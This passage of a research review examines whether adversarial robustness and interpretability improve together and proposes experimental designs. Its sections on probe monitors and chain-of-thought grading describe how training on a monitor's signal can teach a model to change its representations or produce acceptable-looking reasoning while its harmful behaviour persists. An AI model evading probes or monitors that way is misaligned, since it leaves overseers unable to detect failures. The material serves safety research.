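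Kramár and colleagues also claim that their best probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but their results don't support the claim about performance. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it beat the smaller Flash Lite. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

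Other tests show that a probe's performance depends heavily on the input. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier based on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on datasets it had not seen in training. The classifier caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, while LlamaGuard, a language model built for moderation, caught 28.9%. But the classifier caught only 69.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with LlamaGuard's 97.4%, and flagged 6.8% of harmless inputs, compared with LlamaGuard's 3.0%. A stricter threshold cut the classifier's false-positive rate to 3.7% but also reduced the share of jailbreaks it caught to 59.5%.

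The model that a probe monitors can also change. Suppose the probe raises an alarm at a score of 3, and an update to the model adds 2 to every score. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, so a test that checks only the ranking detects no problem, but every harmless request that used to score between 1 and 3 now sets off an alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that ranking tests miss most damaging updates, but that measuring the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts catches most of them.

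### Training against the signal

Developers who can detect harmful behaviour with a probe may want to use its score to train the behaviour away. They could add the score to the loss as a penalty:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\sigma\big(w^{\top}a_\theta(x)+v\big)$$

Here a_θ(x) is the model's activations, w and v are the probe's fixed weights and constant, and σ converts the result into a probability that the behaviour is harmful. Training can reduce this penalty by changing either the behaviour or how the model represents it. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations, and the model represents a harmful plan as (1, 0). If training changes this to (0, 1) and adjusts the later layers to match, the activation the probe reads drops to zero while the behaviour stays the same. Developers can't tell from the score alone whether the behaviour has changed or only its representation.

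The main practical conflict between the two fields is over training on the signals used to detect failures. Making a model robust involves training away every failure anyone can detect, but the more training relies on a signal, the less people can trust it to reveal the failures that remain. Gradient masking creates a similar problem, because measured robustness improves while the model remains vulnerable.

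Kramár and colleagues saw a simple case of optimisation exploiting a measure. They used an automated search to improve their test attacks and counted an attack as successful if the model gave no response, so the search sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the server. They fixed this by counting a missing response as a failed attack, which was possible only because they could see what had gone wrong. A model that has learned to avoid a probe may not leave such an obvious sign.

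An interpretability signal can remain useful after a model is trained on it. Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have readable gradients, and tests with separate attacks showed that the networks had also become more robust. Developers can similarly keep a second probe out of training and use it only for checking. They can also train a new probe after the model changes, which works if the activations still contain the information in a form the probe can read.

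The same conflict affects a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Monitors can check this text for signs of bad behaviour. If an automated grader also evaluates it during training and rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to produce such reasoning without behaving better. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes this direct pressure, but some indirect pressure may remain because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer.

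OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. The company presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company deliberately trained on the chain of thought for a long time.

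A more cautious approach is to use a probe only to find inputs on which the model behaves badly, then train on those inputs and judge the model by its behaviour. The probe's score never enters the loss, so training doesn't directly reward the model for evading the probe. But if developers repeat this many times, they run into the danger Christiano described, because the remaining failures will increasingly be ones the probe misses.

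## What evidence would show that improving one improves the other

In Elimadi's language models and in many image networks, robustness and some measure of interpretability improved together. At least four explanations fit these results, and they predict different outcomes when researchers change one property and hold the others fixed.

Gorton and Lewis favour the superposition explanation, that overlap between features causes both problems. Attackers can exploit this overlap, which also makes units hard to label, so a network with less of it should be harder to fool and easier to understand. The toy networks in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* support the removal explanation, that robust training discards features and the network is easier to explain because it has fewer of them.

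According to the gradient explanation, robust training improves only the gradient maps. It limits how much each pixel can change the output, which makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't necessarily simplify the computation behind it. This would explain why Nourelahi and colleagues found better gradient maps in robust networks but almost no change in GradCAM.

A third factor, such as capacity, training data or clean accuracy, could also affect both properties. Hoedt and colleagues' music model, for example, may owe its robustness to extra data. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, networks with spare capacity gained features during adversarial training, while networks without it lost them. In some networks, training against weak attacks increased the number of features, but training against stronger attacks reduced it below its starting level. A researcher who tested only one network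 width and one attack strength could have found either an increase or a decrease.

Gorton and Lewis argue that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation for it. By that standard, researchers should write down the rival predictions before running the experiment:

| Explanation | Raise ε at the same clean accuracy | Reduce superposition directly | Train for interpretability without shrinking gradients |
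|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition causes both problems | Overlap falls, circuits shrink and people predict the model better | Robust accuracy rises without adversarial training | Robust accuracy rises only if overlap falls |
| Robust training removes features | The network gets easier to explain only as it loses features | Robust accuracy barely changes if the non-robust features remain | Robust accuracy rises only if the network drops non-robust features |
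| Only gradient pictures improve | Gradient maps improve, but circuits and people's predictions do not | Circuits may shrink, but robust accuracy stays the same | Shorter circuits or nameable units bring no robustness |
| A third factor drives both | No consistent change once width and data also match | No more change than in a control with equal width, data and clean accuracy | No more change than in such a control |

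More than one explanation may be partly right, and two of the interventions are harder than they sound. Raising ε normally lowers the robust network's clean accuracy. Researchers can make it match the ordinary network's again by giving the robust network more capacity or data, or by stopping the ordinary network's training early, as Zhang and Zhu did. Either method changes something else that could affect interpretability, so a result that holds under both would be much more convincing.

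Holding the gradient's ℓ2 length fixed can decide a test's result in advance. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 points and the gradient of that lead is (3, 4), which has length 5. The decision boundary is then about 6/5 = 1.2 away. If training turns the gradient to (5, 0), the length and the distance stay the same, so a small ℓ2 attack works as well as before. The ℓ∞ distance depends instead on the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which falls from 7 to 5, so an ℓ∞ attack now needs a shift of about 1.2 rather than 0.86. A fair test would therefore use both kinds of attack, and would also include a control trained on scrambled saliency maps, with gradients of the same length.

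### Measuring robustness

For image classifiers, AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test of robustness. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. But its attacks are fixed, and an unusual defence may defeat all of them without making the model robust. Researchers also need an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. For example, if a model keeps only its strongest activations, the rest have a gradient of zero. An adaptive attack could take its gradients from a smoother copy of the model and try the resulting images on the original.

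Elimadi attacked the word embeddings of language models and rejected any robust model whose loss differed by more than 0.10 between a one-step and a ten-step attack. Two of his six candidates failed. This check catches models that resist only weak attacks, but both attacks follow the gradient, so it would miss gradient masking that defeats both. Studies of language models should also include attacks that change real words, because users can't type a perturbed embedding.

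*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates why a defence should be tested with attacks designed for it. The paper inserts SAEs into Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and finds that attacks designed for the original model work less well when the SAE keeps fewer features active. This is limited evidence that an interpretability tool improves robustness, because the paper concentrates on attacks transferred between the original and modified models rather than attacks designed for the modified model. An attacker who knew about the SAE could optimise an attack against it, and might succeed.

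### Measuring interpretability

The most direct test is whether people can predict a model's output on new inputs. But people can do well without understanding the model. If they just assume it is right, their predictions will be correct 95% of the time for a network with 95% accuracy and 85% of the time for one with 85% accuracy, so the more accurate network will seem easier to understand. Using equal numbers of inputs that each network gets right and wrong reduces this strategy's score to 50% for both. A comparison group that sees no explanations is also needed to measure how much the explanations help.

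A test of whether robustness improves interpretability should use unmodified inputs. On attacked images, people who assume the model is right will score higher with a robust network because it is right more often. Interpretability scores would then rise with robustness because of how the researchers defined the test.

People can't check every feature in a large SAE, so researchers often automate the work. One language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. A high score means the description fits the feature's activity, but not that the network uses the feature. A vague description can also score well if the test contains few near misses.

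These scores depend on the SAE as well as the network. Elimadi cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and one of his own secondary measures reversed direction for one of three SAEs. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the SAE's dictionary on a task with a known structure, the number of features levelled off under a strong enough sparsity penalty. Under a weak penalty, it kept growing because the SAE split features into ever finer parts. Researchers should therefore train several SAEs on each network, using the same settings for every network, and check that they give similar scores.

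Circuit size at a fixed faithfulness measures how much of a network someone would have to study to explain a behaviour, but comparisons between models can depend on how researchers summarise the results. Elimadi's robust model needed fewer connections than the ordinary model at 90% and 95% faithfulness. However, the ordinary model had a larger area under the whole faithfulness curve, 0.87 compared with 0.60, because small circuits reproduced more of its behaviour. Removing one part of a model can also cause another part to compensate, which makes the first part look unimportant.

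Circuit sizes from different studies may not be comparable. Elimadi's connections run between 156 components, each a whole attention head or layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, count connections between individual neurons and channels. They warn that a compact circuit is only a proxy for one that people understand, and interpreting each of three small circuits by hand took about a day of a researcher's work. They measure a circuit by fixing every other part of the model at its average activation, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

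Each measure has different weaknesses, so researchers should use more than one. But the more they use, the more likely they are to find a link by chance. If no link exists, independent tests of twelve pairs of measures have a 46% chance of producing at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the main pair in advance avoids this problem.

### Counting networks instead of images

A claim about a training method is a claim about the networks it produces, so the sample size is the number of trained networks. Testing one network on more images only measures that network more precisely.

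Suppose researchers train one network with each of two methods, attack both on 10,000 images, and measure robust accuracies of 50% and 52%. If every image counts as independent evidence about the methods, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.005. But if retraining with a different random seed typically shifts robust accuracy by 1.5 points, the standard error rises to 2.24 points. The p-value is then about 0.37, because two networks trained the same way would often differ by 2 points.

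The seed affects all the images a network sees, so their results are slightly correlated. With N images and a correlation of ρ between any two results from the same network, the effective number of images is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

In this example ρ is only 0.0009, yet it reduces 10,000 images to the equivalent of 1,000, and adding more images would barely help. The researchers would need about 11 networks per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

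Zhang and colleagues ran their significance test on five samples of 200 generated pictures, but used the same two classifiers for all five. The test therefore compares only those two classifiers on such pictures and doesn't establish how bottleneck models compare with ordinary ones in general. Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and accounted for the dependence between attacks on the same network.

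Elimadi had only one ordinary model for each of two collections of training text. At 95% faithfulness, these models needed 16,000 and 8,000 connections, while the corresponding robust models each needed 2,000. These eightfold and fourfold differences are larger than the twofold difference between the two ordinary models. This is encouraging, but two ordinary models are too few to estimate how much such models vary.

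### Weight-sparse models as an intervention

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. For image networks, one option is to widen the last layer before the class scores. If d classes have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and d is larger than m, then according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* their squared overlaps must add up to at least

$$\frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

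A ResNet-18 computes the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so the squared cosine similarities between the classes' weight vectors must sum to at least about 953, counting each pair twice. Widening the layer to 1,000 would lower that minimum to zero, but training may not reach it, since units can mix features even when there is room to keep them apart. Stevinson and colleagues also found little gain in robust accuracy when they removed most of the overlap between ten classes. A convincing test has to reduce superposition throughout the network.

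Gao and colleagues at OpenAI offer a way to try this. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many units.

These models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code about equally well. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the string.

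A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. They also expected unmatched brackets in a comment to make a flat list look nested. Both attacks worked, and long lists also worked against dense models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit therefore helped researchers find an attack. The weakness comes from the averaging rather than from interference between features, so removing superposition wouldn't fix it.

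In models trained with sparse weights, some concepts are still spread across several units that also have other functions, so superposition is not fully removed. These models also differ from dense models in other ways that could explain any difference in robustness. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability, and they keep only about a quarter of their activations. Removing activations also increases the risk of gradient masking.

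Varying width and sparsity separately would help test whether superposition causes vulnerability. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, wider models were both more capable and easier to interpret. With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. If superposition causes vulnerability, robustness should rise in both cases, but if robustness depends on capacity instead, it should rise only in the wider models.

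Gao and colleagues' main experiments don't include a general robustness test, but they have released their sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a pair of models, one sparse and one dense, from work on the SimpleStories dataset. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Attacking such a pair would be an easy pilot study, although one pair can't establish what weight sparsity does in general. Researchers can now at least approximate the missing intervention in small models.

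### Two feasible studies

In the image study, researchers could train 11 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 in each of six ways: ordinary training, adversarial training at two strengths, weight-sparse training, training for readable gradients, and training on scrambled gradients of the same length. Before training, they would add a faint pattern to most images of each class, changing no pixel value by more than 1 out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 2 out of 255 could reverse these patterns, so they would be non-robust features known in advance.

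To check that weight sparsity reduced superposition, researchers would need to estimate how much the features' directions overlap in each network, which they can do for the features they know. They could also use probes to test whether robust networks still represent the patterns. They would measure robustness with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, and interpretability mainly by how well people predict the networks' answers on unmodified images, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

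For the language study, researchers could train ten dense and ten weight-sparse models on simple stories and make three copies of each. They would train one copy further on ordinary text, one with random noise added to its word embeddings, and one with adversarial perturbations of the same size. Elimadi's study had no random-noise control, so it can't show whether random noise would also produce the smaller circuits. Each model's three copies would be compared with one another, so the sample size is ten for each type of model.

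The main interpretability measure would be circuit size at 90% faithfulness, with a connection defined the same way in every model. The researchers would attack both embeddings and words, and test several abilities besides the one whose circuit they measure. Testing other abilities is important because Elimadi's models kept their ability to choose the right name but got steadily worse at comparing years as they became more robust.

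| Explanation | Image result that would count against it | Language result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition causes both problems | Features overlap less in sparse networks, but the networks are no harder to fool at the same clean accuracy | Sparse models have smaller circuits, but attacks raise their loss as much as in dense models |
| Robust training removes features | People predict robust networks better, although probes find the faint patterns as easily as in ordinary networks | Circuits shrink in adversarially trained copies that keep all the tested abilities |
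| Only gradient pictures improve | People predict robust networks better without seeing any gradient maps | Adversarially trained copies have smaller circuits than ordinary copies |
| A third factor drives both | Robust networks remain easier to predict after researchers match width, data and clean accuracy in both ways | Adversarially trained copies have smaller circuits than random-noise copies with the same clean loss |

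Failing to find a predicted effect counts against an explanation only if the study was large enough to detect it. Researchers would therefore have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and run a pilot study to estimate how much networks trained in the same way vary. Elimadi's results already count somewhat against the gradient explanation, since circuit size doesn't depend on how a saliency map looks. They are less informative about whether more robustness brings more interpretability. At 95% faithfulness, all six of his adversarially trained models on the main text collection needed 2,000 connections, although the attack raised the least robust model's loss by 0.655 and the most robust model's by 0.362. Testing more closely spaced circuit sizes would show whether the benefit stops growing or the measurement was too coarse to detect further gains.
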